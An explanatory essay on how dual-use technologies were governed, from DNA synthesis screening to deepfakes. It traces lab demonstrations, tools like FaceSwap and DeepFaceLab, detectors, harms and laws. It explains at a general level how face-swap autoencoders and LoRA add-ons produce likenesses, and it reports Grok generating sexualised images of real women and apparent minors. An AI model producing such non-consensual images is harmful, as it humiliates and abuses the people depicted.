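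There were 69 signers that week, according to the newsletter of a national biotechnology commission, NSCEB (2026). Among them were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Inglesby, Ebright and Nickels also signed. The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry, which is easier than asking it to regulate their own. But the signers also included the head of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, and the chair of the consortium. Companies that already pay for screening would gain from a law that made their rivals pay for it too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support among the reasons the idea has got so far, and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation in its favor, among the risks.

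On 5 November the White House issued a new screening policy. Scientists with federal life sciences money must buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that a government standards institute has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The letter can't have prompted this policy, because the president had ordered it thirteen months earlier. The letter may have hurried officials along, but nobody has produced evidence of that. The DNA companies' voluntary practice of checking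 sequences and customers clearly shaped the rule, which makes the companies more influential than the virologists who paused their work in 2012.

Congress has not done what the signers asked. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already introduced a bill to require screening by every company selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. On 12 November bipartisan bills were still pending in both chambers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging their sponsors to merge them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. Until a law passes, a private buyer can legally order from a supplier that doesn't screen, and a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start screening.

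## Synthetic media in research laboratories, 1997 to 2019

Faking a video requires no secure laboratory or controlled materials, so governments could never have restricted synthetic media the way they partly restrict work on viruses. For about twenty years the main barrier was skill. A convincing fake of someone speaking required a film studio's effects department or a research group with years of experience in computer graphics. No single funder could set rules for these groups the way the NIH had for recombinant DNA. Samsung, Google, Facebook and Intel all helped fund the best-known project, at the University of Washington.

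### Faces

In 1997 three researchers at Interval Research, a company in Palo Alto, California, built Video Rewrite, the first system to automate every step of matching a person's lips in old footage to a new soundtrack. *Forrest Gump* had recently shown President Kennedy speaking new lines, which took laborious editing. Video Rewrite cut footage of a person talking into clips of three speech sounds each, picked the clips that best fitted the new soundtrack, and blended the mouths into a background video. The researchers filmed a woman telling a fairy tale for about eight minutes and labelled only 26 of 14,218 images by hand. With two minutes of footage from the Cuban missile crisis, they made Kennedy say "I never met Forrest Gump". His lips fluttered a little, because the system rarely found exactly the sounds it needed. The researchers put the results on their website and suggested uses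 in dubbing, teleconferencing and special effects, but didn't discuss misuse.

*Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) reports that most systems after Video Rewrite needed the subject to come to a laboratory and read prepared sentences. This was slow and expensive, but it meant that researchers could only fake people who cooperated. Systems that worked from existing footage, as Video Rewrite had, removed that safeguard.

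Face2Face, which a mostly German group presented in 2016, altered facial expressions in ordinary YouTube clips. When someone made a face at a webcam, a politician in the clip made the same face almost immediately. The program fitted a three-dimensional model to each person's face and copied the expression from one to the other. It filled in the mouth with the closest match from the politician's own footage, so the clip had to show the mouth in enough positions. It ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and it worked poorly on people with beards or long hair.

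In a later version of *Face2Face* (2019), Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues included a section on misuse. They warned that anyone who combined their system with a voice impersonator could defame people or spread fake news. They wrote that film studios had been altering footage for thirty years, but that Face2Face made this "accessible to non-experts". They called for better fraud detection and watermarking, which hides a signal in a file so that software can recognise it later.

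The Face2Face team published its method but not its code. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) noted that nobody had turned Face2Face into an easy-to-use product in three years, and thought this made harmful use much less likely. That seems right, but it's hard to tell how much the team withheld the code for safety. One member, Matthias Nießner, co-founded the synthetic video company Synthesia in 2017, so he also had a commercial reason not to release the code.

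A University of Washington group collected 17 hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses and used 14 of them to train a neural network to predict the shape of his mouth from the sound of his voice. Other software then drew a matching mouth and blended it into a different video of him. Someone had to choose the frames that showed his teeth best. Preparing the footage took about two weeks on ten computers. After that, a 66-second clip took 45 minutes to make on one processor core, or three minutes on 24.

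Suwajanakorn and colleagues chose Obama because plenty of high-quality footage of him was in the public domain. CereProc, a speech company in Edinburgh, had built an artificial George W. Bush voice from his weekly addresses for the same reason. The addresses were "completely copyright-free", its chief scientist, Matthew Aylett, says in Radiolab's *Breaking News* (2019), a re-release of an earlier radio documentary. Copyright therefore gave presidents less protection than private people, although a fake of a president could do more political damage.

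Steven Seitz, one of the University of Washington researchers, said that the group had "very consciously decided against" putting other people's words into someone's mouth, according to the university's *Lip-syncing Obama* (2017). The group used only words that Obama had spoken. This was a real but weak limit, because an editor can reverse someone's meaning without adding a word. Shahani (2017) reported in *Computer Scientists Demonstrate The Potential For Faking Video* that the demonstration cut whole sentences from Obama's speeches and changed the order of others. In one harmless example, he gives the deadline for enrolling in health insurance and then the web address, though he had said them in the opposite order with many words in between. The limit also partly matched what the system could do, since the network had learned only from Obama's voice.

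Nobody else had to follow Seitz's rule. The group had posted its paper, a demonstration video and a list of the training videos, and an outside programmer rebuilt the step that converts sound to mouth shapes, according to the project page *Learning Lip Sync from Audio*. That December, less than five months after Seitz's statement, researchers in Montreal published ObamaNet, which generated both Obama's voice and his lip movements from any typed text. Several of them had founded the voice-cloning company Lyrebird.

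### Voices

Adobe demonstrated a program called VoCo at its conference in November 2016. The researcher Zeyu Jin took a recording of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key saying that he had kissed his dogs and his wife. By editing a transcript, Jin made Key say that he had kissed "Jordan three times", three words that weren't in the recording. Jordan Peele, Key's comedy partner, was hosting the event and reacted with horror. VoCo needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech to imitate their voice, and worked best with 40.

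When a Radiolab reporter asked to try Adobe's VoCo, the product manager said the company hadn't shared it with anybody and that he didn't have a copy himself. Adobe called VoCo a research project, according to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016). A spokeswoman said that it "may or may not be released" and that Adobe was studying ways to detect its use, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Adobe Voco 'Photoshop-for-voice' arouses controversy*. VoCo never became a product. Adobe may have worried about misuse, but it may equally have been unhappy with the quality or the likely sales. IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces* pointed out that watermarks wouldn't help much if other companies didn't use them.

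In April 2017, Lyrebird released imitations of Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton and said that it could copy a voice from one minute of audio. It planned to offer the technology to everyone, so that people would learn that recordings could be faked. But Ovadya and Whittlestone reported that it made copying someone without consent harder by requiring users to read out particular phrases, so they couldn't just upload a recording of somebody else. Unlike Seitz's rule, this requirement limited customers as well as the company.

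In May 2019 the Toronto company Dessa released a clip of the podcaster Joe Rogan saying things he had never said. Dessa's *We Just Created The Deepest Deepfake Yet. Here's Why* (2019) explains that its engineers used eight hours of clean audio, cut into about 4,000 sentences. The clip drew more than two million views and the attention of David Barstow, a *New York Times* reporter who had become interested in deepfakes after his son showed him one of Obama that Jordan Peele had made as a warning. Barstow asked whether Dessa could add video, which the company was already considering, and it agreed to let the newspaper film the work for a documentary. Dessa used an existing face-swapping tool and an actor built like Rogan. The actor had to match the fake speech exactly while moving naturally, but his first successful takes looked wrong because he stared at one spot without blinking.

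Dessa withheld the model, code and data because it thought swindlers could easily use them. It argued that they were more dangerous than GPT-2, the text generator OpenAI had held back that year, because someone spreading text would still need to build websites and attract readers. Dessa said it wanted to warn the public before criminals caught up. It may also have wanted publicity, which is useful to a small company, and the payments firm Square bought it a few months later. Withholding the code somewhat hurt Dessa's reputation among researchers, who expect to be able to check one another's work.

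Radiolab tested how easy it was to make a fake video by trying to make one. CereProc supplied voices of Bush and Obama telling a joke, but the hosts thought the voices were terrible. Two graduate students at the University of Southern California then failed to animate the video because it showed Obama's face from the side and the lighting was wrong. A second attempt, with a simpler video of Obama and only a few changed words, was convincing enough to unsettle the staff. So in 2017 outsiders could make a convincing fake cheaply, but only with expert help and carefully chosen material.

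### Did the demonstrations prepare the public?

The makers of these systems often argued that showing people a fake would make them harder to fool. Thies and colleagues hoped their demonstrations would teach people to think more critically about video. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman of the Washington group told Radiolab that people who knew about fake videos would be more sceptical, though she added, "My guess, I don't know."

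Photographs give some reason to doubt that a general warning about deepfakes would protect people. By 2010 Photoshop was twenty years old and nearly everyone knew that pictures could be altered. That year the psychologist Steven Frenda and the magazine *Slate* showed more than 5,000 readers doctored pictures of political events that had never happened, without telling them the pictures were fake. According to Hopwood's *Manipulating the evidence with deepfake technology*, half the readers remembered the events and 27% recalled seeing them on the news. Liberals were more likely to remember Bush on holiday during Hurricane Katrina, and conservatives were more likely to remember Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. The fact-checking site Snopes (2017) noted that doctored photographs still often fooled people. The comparison isn't perfect, since nobody had warned Frenda's readers about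 those particular pictures, but a general warning about deepfakes doesn't identify particular fakes either.

Some evidence points the other way. Hancock and Bailenson note that spam emails are much less effective than they used to be, partly because people recognise them. They also describe a Korean study in which a course about deepfakes made people less likely to believe one. But the course included teaching, which is more than people get from watching an impressive demonstration.

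Demonstrations can also make people distrust real recordings. In an early experiment that Hancock and Bailenson cite, a deepfake rarely misled viewers completely, but it left them less certain about what they saw and less trusting of the news. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting doctored images who was then at Dartmouth College, warned in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (2019) that anyone would be able to claim a real recording was fake. People were already making such claims. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention a coup attempt in Gabon, which its leaders justified partly by claiming that a video was fake, and a Malaysian minister whose defenders said the same about a sex tape.

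The demonstrations reached millions of people, including reporters who could explain the problem, and probably made viewers more suspicious. But the makers had no evidence that viewers became better at telling fake recordings from real ones, which is what they needed to show. An expert on Science Friday has since said that people do no better than chance with still images and only a little better with video.

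Demonstrations may also give criminals ideas. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "attention hazard" and give voice cloning for telephone fraud as an example. But they think some public alarm may be needed before telephone companies stop callers from faking their numbers, a trick that makes such fraud easier. By July 2019 criminals were using artificial voices to steal money, though nobody has shown that they got the idea from Adobe, Lyrebird or Dessa.

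### Building detectors

Some of the people who made fakes also thought their work would help detect fakes. The University of Washington suggested running the Obama system in reverse, from video to sound, to test whether a recording was real. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman told Radiolab that she wasn't too worried because the technology was "reversible". Her colleague Supasorn Suwajanakorn went on to work on Reality Defender, a browser plug-in meant to flag suspicious videos automatically.

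Farid was less hopeful, and thought it would always be easier to make a fake than to detect one. He told Radiolab he could probably catch about 75% of fakes by the best counterfeiters, but that each image took him half a day to a day, and news organisations sometimes gave him twenty minutes.

Detection software could work faster than people, but it needed many fakes to learn from. In 2018 Andreas Rössler and colleagues, including Thies and Nießner, published FaceForensics, a collection of about half a million images from over 1,000 videos that they had altered with Face2Face. This was a sensible way to release dangerous work, because it gave other researchers the fakes without the tool that made them. A larger version in 2019 included four kinds of forgery and 1.8 million altered images. The best detector judged 99% of the uncompressed images correctly, compared with about 69% for human volunteers.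 When the group compressed the images heavily, as social networks often do, the detector fell to 81% and the volunteers to 59%.

Those scores came from tests on the same kinds of forgery that the detector had trained on. In September 2019 Google released thousands of fake videos made with paid, consenting actors. Dessa found that a detector trained on Google's fakes did badly on deepfakes from YouTube, and *The New York Times* reported that it failed more than 40% of the time. Dessa's engineers improved the detector by adding real-world examples to its training data, and they published the code. In 2020 the winning detector in Facebook's contest classified only about 65% of unfamiliar videos correctly.

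These results fit the doubts Seitz expressed in a 2018 talk. According to Hancock and Bailenson, he compared deception and detection to an arms race in which the deceivers had the early advantage. To explain his view, they point out that many deepfake programs use generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes while another tries to tell them from real images, and training continues until the first can fool the second. They conclude that a successful program has by definition already beaten detection.

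That conclusion is too strong. A program that fools the detector it trained against can't necessarily fool every other detector, and the FaceForensics detectors caught most of the kinds of fakes they were trained on. Seitz's own system didn't train against a detector. A better argument for his view is that a forger can test a new fake against any published detector before releasing it, whereas a detector usually needs examples of a new method before it can recognise it reliably. There were many new methods to detect, as the number of published papers on deepfakes rose from 3 in 2017 to over 250 in 2018 to 2020, according to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020).

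### Ovadya and Whittlestone's proposals

By 2019 each laboratory or company was deciding for itself what to release. Aviv Ovadya, a technologist, had been warning of an "information apocalypse" in which propagandists would use synthetic media tools to distort reality, as Science Friday's *The Reality-Distorting Tools of the Future* describes. In 2019 Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, tried to turn the argument over openness into a set of practical choices, but didn't recommend any one of them.

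| Choice | Options they listed | A case from the time |
|---|---|---|
| What to release | A working program, code, training data, a trained model, a paper, or only the idea | Face2Face's makers released the paper but not the code |
| When | Immediately, on a set date, after regular reviews, after an outside event such as another group's replication, or in steps of increasing power | OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps |
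| To whom | Anyone, people who apply, people with an audited safety rating, or a trusted circle of research groups | Synthesia worked only with clients it had vetted |

They also listed safeguards for the products, such as asking the person being imitated for consent, adding watermarks, keeping a central record of every altered file, and not trying to defeat detectors.

Their main reason for caution was what they called the "access ratchet": once a harmful technique is easy and profitable, it is very hard to make it difficult again. Researchers could generate realistic faces of nonexistent people more than a year before websites let anyone do it with a click. Before those websites, people setting up false accounts often used photographs of real people, which an image search could expose.

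Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledged the obstacles to holding research back. Two harmless pieces of research can be dangerous together, as a lip-syncing system and a voice cloner are. Progress comes in small steps, so it's hard to say which step is the dangerous one. Researchers who hold back may be overtaken by others who don't, much as ObamaNet overtook Seitz's rule. Ovadya and Whittlestone answered that a delay could still help if people used the time to build defences. This is reasonable, but it depends on somebody building them, and the detectors of 2019 weren't reliable enough.

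They thought the burden was too heavy for individual researchers, who often vetted strangers who asked for a model by searching for their names online. They wanted funders to pay for experts who could assess the risks of a proposed project, a shared system for vetting people who asked for sensitive work, and organisations to manage its release. They also asked for regular workshops at the main conferences and for researchers to assess the likely effects of their work when they proposed or published it.

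Conferences adopted part of the last request from Ovadya and Whittlestone. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist, which since 2023 has asked authors about safeguards for high-risk models, including image generators. Authors may answer no if they explain why. CVPR, the computer vision conference where Face2Face appeared, encouraged but did not require authors to discuss harms. Ovadya and Whittlestone deserve little of the credit, because a group of computer scientists had proposed such statements in 2018, and Ovadya and Whittlestone cited that proposal.

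Companies mostly adopted the safeguards for products. Microsoft requires customers to apply before they can build a custom voice, and to submit a recording of the speaker's consent. In 2023 Adobe, OpenAI, Synthesia, TikTok and others signed a voluntary framework from the non-profit Partnership on AI, which covers consent and telling audiences that media is synthetic. These steps resemble those on the 2019 list, but Lyrebird and Synthesia were already taking similar ones when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote it.

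The shared institutions don't seem to have followed. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, lets people who post a model approve each download request, but they still have to judge the requesters themselves.

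## Deepfakes as a consumer tool and the laws that followed

The makers of Face2Face withheld its code, which kept outsiders from using their system but couldn't stop someone from building a different one at home. In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" started posting pornographic videos with film stars' faces on the performers' bodies. According to *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021), he used only public data and TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning library, and took the idea from a research paper by the chipmaker Nvidia.

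Pu and colleagues explain how FaceSwap, an early free program for making deepfakes, works. It uses autoencoders, neural networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. The program trains one encoder on both people's faces but a separate decoder for each person. Because the encoder is shared, its code mostly captures things that vary in either face, such as expression and head angle, while each decoder learns what one person looks like. To make a fake, the program encodes a frame of the performer and rebuilds it with the film star's decoder, so the star appears with the performer's expression.

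The Reddit forum for deepfakes opened on 2 November 2017, according to Timothy Anderson, an engineer at Stanford. Samantha Cole, a reporter at Vice's Motherboard, wrote the first in-depth article about the videos that December. In January 2018 a different Reddit user released FakeApp, which let people who couldn't program run the algorithm. Hany Farid, a specialist in doctored images, said in Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn*, "Now some guy in his mother's basement with a PC can create it." The Next Web (2018) reported on 25 January that the forum had grown to 15,000 members in six weeks.

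Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, about three months after it opened. No law required Reddit to do so. Some users objected. One, quoted in Deutsche Welle's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*, asked, "If they're clearly fake, what's the problem?"

### Free software, phone apps and image generators

By the time the forum closed, volunteers had already put the code on GitHub, the main website for sharing programs, where it became FaceSwap. Its developers wrote on the project page that nobody outside universities had paid attention to earlier face-swapping code because it was "confusing and fragmentary". In 2018 another group developed a copy of FaceSwap into DeepFaceLab. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) compares the program to a point-and-shoot camera and says it can run on a graphics card with only two gigabytes of memory.

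DeepFaceLab soon became the dominant deepfake tool. Pu and colleagues collected 1,062 deepfakes from YouTube and could identify the tool behind 241 of them, usually because the maker had named it. DeepFaceLab had produced 94% of those 241. The researchers left out pornography, so their figures don't show which tools people used for that.

Phone apps were even easier to use. Zao, a Chinese app that went viral in 2019, needed only one photograph to put its user into a film scene. It was also fairly safe, because users could only choose from clips the company supplied. Other apps had no such limit. About a year after Cole's first reports, people could use simple apps to "strip" the clothes off any woman in a photograph, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). One of them, DeepNude, caused such an outcry in June 2019 that its maker withdrew it within days of Motherboard's report. *Moderating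 model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that users who already had copies shared them on GitHub.

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it on their own computer. People soon adapted it to draw particular individuals using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file on pictures of one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a high-end home computer. Once someone shares the add-on, other people can make pictures of that person without training their own.

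### How little skill it took

*Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues, 2023) tested how much skill a deepfake required. Thirty-nine people recruited through a university mailing list had two hours to make a fake video in which Kevin, a member of the research team, announced that he was in a deepfake. They got three hours of footage of Kevin and a recording of someone else speaking the sentence, and could use any tool they could find. Nine of them (23%) produced a fake with both sound and picture, and about half produced neither.

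Later, 29 of the same people tried again with two free programs that the researchers had chosen, along with tutorials. This time 17 of them, or 59%, succeeded. The researchers concluded that the main difficulties were finding the right tool and getting it to run.

The two sessions aren't directly comparable, because everyone in the second had already practised once and the people who came back may have been keener. But if all ten who stayed away had tried and failed, the success rate would still have been 44%, so the choice of tools probably did matter. The participants also weren't complete novices. All had taken at least one course in computing or visual effects, and staff advised anyone who was stuck for more than ten minutes.

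Five examiners, who knew that the videos might be fake, judged that none of the first batch realistically showed Kevin speaking the sentence. With the sound off, the second batch looked real to all five, but the voice sounded only vaguely like Kevin's and the lips were slightly out of sync. Detection software rated every video in that batch as suspicious.

Both difficulties have since shrunk. The makers of a later hobby program on GitHub advertise that it needs one picture of a face and no training. *New Tool for Creating Deepfakes for Free Rekindles Debate on the Dangers* (Márquez and Mora) describes Deep-Live-Cam, a free program that swaps faces in live video. By the end of 2025, users of the social network X could get an altered picture of a woman just by typing a reply to her photograph that asked Grok, X's chatbot, to put her in a bikini.

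### What the developers thought they could do

The volunteers behind the free tools had norms. FaceSwap's developers wrote on the project page that the program was not for "changing faces without consent or with the intent of hiding its use", and promised a "zero tolerance approach" to anyone who used it unethically. They also wrote that they were troubled that people could misuse it. In their later book, excerpted in Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, they repeated the rules but acknowledged that people had already misused the program.

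DeepFaceLab's developers, Petrov and colleagues, argued that their work helped defend against deepfakes. They wrote that it gave researchers high-quality fakes for training detectors, and that Facebook's detection contest had used data made with their methods. Pu and colleagues reported that none of the research datasets they examined, including the contest's, used DeepFaceLab. Without more detail about how Facebook made its videos, it's hard to say who was right. Petrov and colleagues also thought that teaching the public about deepfakes mattered more than catching each fake, which was similar to the laboratories' argument for their demonstrations.

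For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven members of an unnamed open-source deepfake project about why they thought they could or couldn't prevent misuse. The interviewees were all men and included leaders, moderators and users. The group was small and the project was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other projects were probably less scrupulous.

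Most of the interviewees felt they had very little control. The project's free-software licence let anyone run the program for any purpose, and they saw this as settled. Changing the licence would have been hard, because many past contributors, some of them anonymous, would have had to agree. But Widder and colleagues point out that one of the leaders who complained about the licence had helped to choose it.

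The leaders had considered adding a pornography filter and a watermark, but decided against both because anyone could delete them from public code. One leader also feared that people would move to an unrestricted copy run by a community with no ethical rules, which would make matters worse. Others thought that the user alone was to blame, and one said that nobody blames the paint manufacturer for an offensive painting. Still others thought that the technology would spread whatever they did.

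A user of the project disagreed, and his argument is the best one in the study. He said that people who want to make abusive pornography mostly don't care how the software works and just want the result, so a filter in the program would stop many of them, even though a good programmer could remove it. Because one skilled person can package the work for everyone else, the filter might only have delayed the abuse, but that would have been more than the project achieved without one.

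The leaders refused to help people make pornography and banned those who asked for advice. This could matter when the tools were hard to use and novices needed help, but it mattered less with each easier version, and the leaders were working to make the program easier. Their refusal also had limits. One leader said that crash reports sometimes showed him that people were using the program for pornography. He tried not to look, because the reports helped him fix bugs.

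The project adopted some of its ethical positions under outside pressure. Google had dropped it from search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and the chat service Discord had banned some of its members. One leader told Widder and colleagues that the public statement on ethics was a response to these actions. He then adopted a code of conduct because GitHub required one before it would remove the login page.

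Later developers tried the restrictive licence that the interviewees had thought impossible. Gorwa and Veale describe a family of licences that withdraw permission from anyone who uses a model for certain purposes, including making realistic fakes of people without disclosing that they are fake. Stable Diffusion came with such a licence, which depended on someone noticing a breach and acting on it, and people made thousands of deepfake models from the model anyway.

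Companies that host or fund the tools have had more success. In May 2025 Civitai, the biggest site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Its terms had already prohibited sexual images of identifiable people.

### Who was harmed

In 2019 the detection company Deeptrace counted the deepfake videos it could find online and reported that 96% were pornography made without consent. Nearly all of the women in them were celebrities, according to Widder and colleagues. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (January 2019) reported that ordinary women were also targets. For 2023, *The Ethical Implications of AI in Creative Industries* (2025) repeats a figure of 98% from the company Home Security Heroes, along with a rise of more than 550% in deepfake content since 2019.

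Neither company could count videos that people kept or shared privately, and both had a commercial interest in the subject. The 2019 figure is also out of date, though Kirkpatrick (2026) still calls it recent in *Deepfakes at Face Value*. It dates from a time when a hobbyist needed days to make a convincing video, and most abuse now involves still pictures that take seconds to make.

Hawkins and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for 2025, though they counted tools rather than pictures. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 models they examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and the match with the 2019 figure is a coincidence.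 Not every model was for sexual images, and one person may have downloaded many, but each model can produce any number of pictures. They also couldn't count models that people shared privately.

In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group saw the images but not the users' requests, so the total probably includes images of people who consented or who don't exist. Even a small fraction of that total would exceed the 14,678 deepfake videos that Deeptrace found online in 2019. X restricted the feature within weeks. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material, found 3,440 AI-made videos of it in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

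### Laws on intimate images

The first laws came from American states. In July 2019 Virginia extended its ban on "revenge porn", the sharing of someone's intimate pictures without consent, to cover faked ones. That autumn California gave victims of sexual deepfakes the right to sue. Texas and California also restricted sharing deceptive videos of candidates shortly before an election. By 2025 nearly every state had some law on deepfakes.

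The laws on sexual deepfakes have lasted better than those on political ones. American courts strongly protect political speech, even when it is false. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a newer California law on election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, anyone who knowingly publishes a real or faked intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is three years if the image shows a child. Threatening to publish one is also a crime. Websites that carry users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and since 19 May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission has been able to penalise those that don't comply. The first criminal conviction came in spring 2026, when a man in Ohio pleaded guilty.

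Civil liberties groups accepted the need for a criminal law but objected to the removal rule. A website that gets a request has two days to decide whether it's genuine and faces no penalty for removing too much, so people could use the rule to suppress lawful pictures. President Trump gave these groups an argument when he told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself, too." The critics included the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for laws against intimate image abuse.

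For images of adults, the Act covers publishing and threatening to publish, but not making the image. This leaves out the case that divided Widder's interviewees. One of them thought that making a sexual deepfake of someone was acceptable if nobody else ever saw it. Kirkpatrick argues that it is wrong even if the person never finds out and comes to no harm, because people have a right to decide what others do with their likeness. He compares it to trespassing on someone's land without damaging anything. He acknowledges that some people don't share this intuition and may see a private deepfake as an extension of a sexual fantasy. There is also a practical argument for banning the making of such images, which is that the maker can release one at any time, and a victim can complain about publication only after the damage is done.

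British law has moved towards Kirkpatrick's view. The Online Safety Act of 2023 banned sharing sexual deepfakes, but Hawkins and colleagues note that people criticised it for not covering the making of them. Since February 2026, making one or asking someone else to make one has also been a crime in England and Wales.

In May 2026, four months after the Grok scandal, negotiators for the European Union's parliament and member states agreed to add AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child abuse material, to the AI Act's list of banned practices. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban could work against a company like X, which has offices and revenue in Europe, but it will do much less about an open-weight model on somebody's own computer.

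### Labels and provenance

Other rules address deception. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. People who publish deepfakes in the course of their work must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter requirements for art and satire. These duties began in August 2026, though generators already on the market had until December to add the marks.

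The marks depend on technical standards, and the most widely used comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Intel and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record to each file, stating what made it and how it has been changed. If anyone alters the picture or the record afterwards without adding a new signed entry, the signature no longer matches. The standard helps honest publishers show that their pictures are real, but it can't expose a forger who leaves the record out, because most pictures never had one and taking a screenshot removes it.

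California now requires this sort of marking. Since August 2026, the makers of large AI generators have had to put hidden provenance data in their output and offer the public a free tool for checking it. From 2027, large online platforms will have to show users the data.

Labeling sexual images as fake doesn't help much. The videos on Reddit in 2017 were posted in a forum whose name marked them as fakes, and everyone there knew what they were. They still humiliated the women in them, which answers the user who asked what the problem was if they were clearly fake.

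### Who pressed for the rules

The intimate image laws were mostly the work of campaigners. Before deepfakes appeared, the law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks had argued for state laws against revenge porn, and Franks had drafted a model law. Virginia therefore only had to amend an existing statute. In California, the actors' union supported the 2019 law that let victims sue. In Britain, Charlotte Owen, a member of the House of Lords, pressed the government to ban making sexual deepfakes, with support from victims and the law professor Clare McGlynn.

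Two teenagers, Elliston Berry of Texas and Francesca Mani of New Jersey, became the public faces of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In October 2023, boys at their schools had used AI to make nude pictures of them and other girls. Berry's pictures stayed on Snapchat for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. The Act's 48-hour removal rule responds directly to that delay, which is stronger evidence of her influence than politicians' remarks at the signing. Such cases weren't rare. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

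Journalists had an effect earlier. Reddit and other sites acted within weeks of Cole's reporting, and DeepNude's maker acted within days. Researchers supplied some of the numbers, and members of Congress often cited Deeptrace's 96% figure.

The Face2Face team had warned about defamation and fake news, and the University of Washington group's rule was against putting new words in someone's mouth. Neither group had focused on sexual images. Widder and colleagues cite research showing that public debate also gave more attention to viewers whom a deepfake might fool than to the women in deepfake pornography.

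Technical experts had more influence when the concern was deception. In June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes. Its four witnesses included Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director; David Doermann, who had run the Pentagon's research on detecting altered media; and Citron, who described what a pornographic deepfake had done to the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. The first federal law on deepfakes, enacted that December, ordered a report on foreign governments' use of them and set up a prize for detection tools, but gave no protection to women targeted as Ayyub was.

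The labelling rules come closest to what the laboratories asked for. The Face2Face team had called for watermarking, and EU law now requires something like it, but this is weak evidence of influence because watermarks for digital pictures are much older than deepfakes. Adobe's role is easier to trace. It demonstrated its voice-cloning program VoCo in 2016, began work on provenance in 2019, and helped write the standard that companies now use to comply with the laws. Adobe also sells the software that attaches the provenance records, so it had both commercial and public reasons to want the standard.

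## AI laboratories that held back models: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

When Jack Clark of OpenAI testified at the deepfake hearing in June 2019, his company was holding back a text generator for fear that people would misuse it. Clark had also helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 people from universities, think tanks and companies that grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Their main worry was that AI would remove a trade-off that limits attackers. A swindler can send one clumsy email to a million people, or study one victim and write a convincing message, but skilled labour costs too much to do that for a million victims. Software that studied the victims and wrote the messages would make it affordable.

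Brundage, Avin and colleagues urged AI researchers to learn from fields with more experience handling dangerous knowledge, especially computer security. They suggested that researchers explore voluntary measures such as assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, and letting people use a system through a central service instead of giving them a copy.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for several paragraphs in the same style. OpenAI's best-known example was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which GPT-2 took ten tries to produce. OpenAI published its method and a small version of the model, but kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people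 would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, so it hoped at most to gain some time to discuss the problem.

OpenAI called its approach staged release, which means publishing weaker versions of a model before stronger ones while watching for misuse. The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

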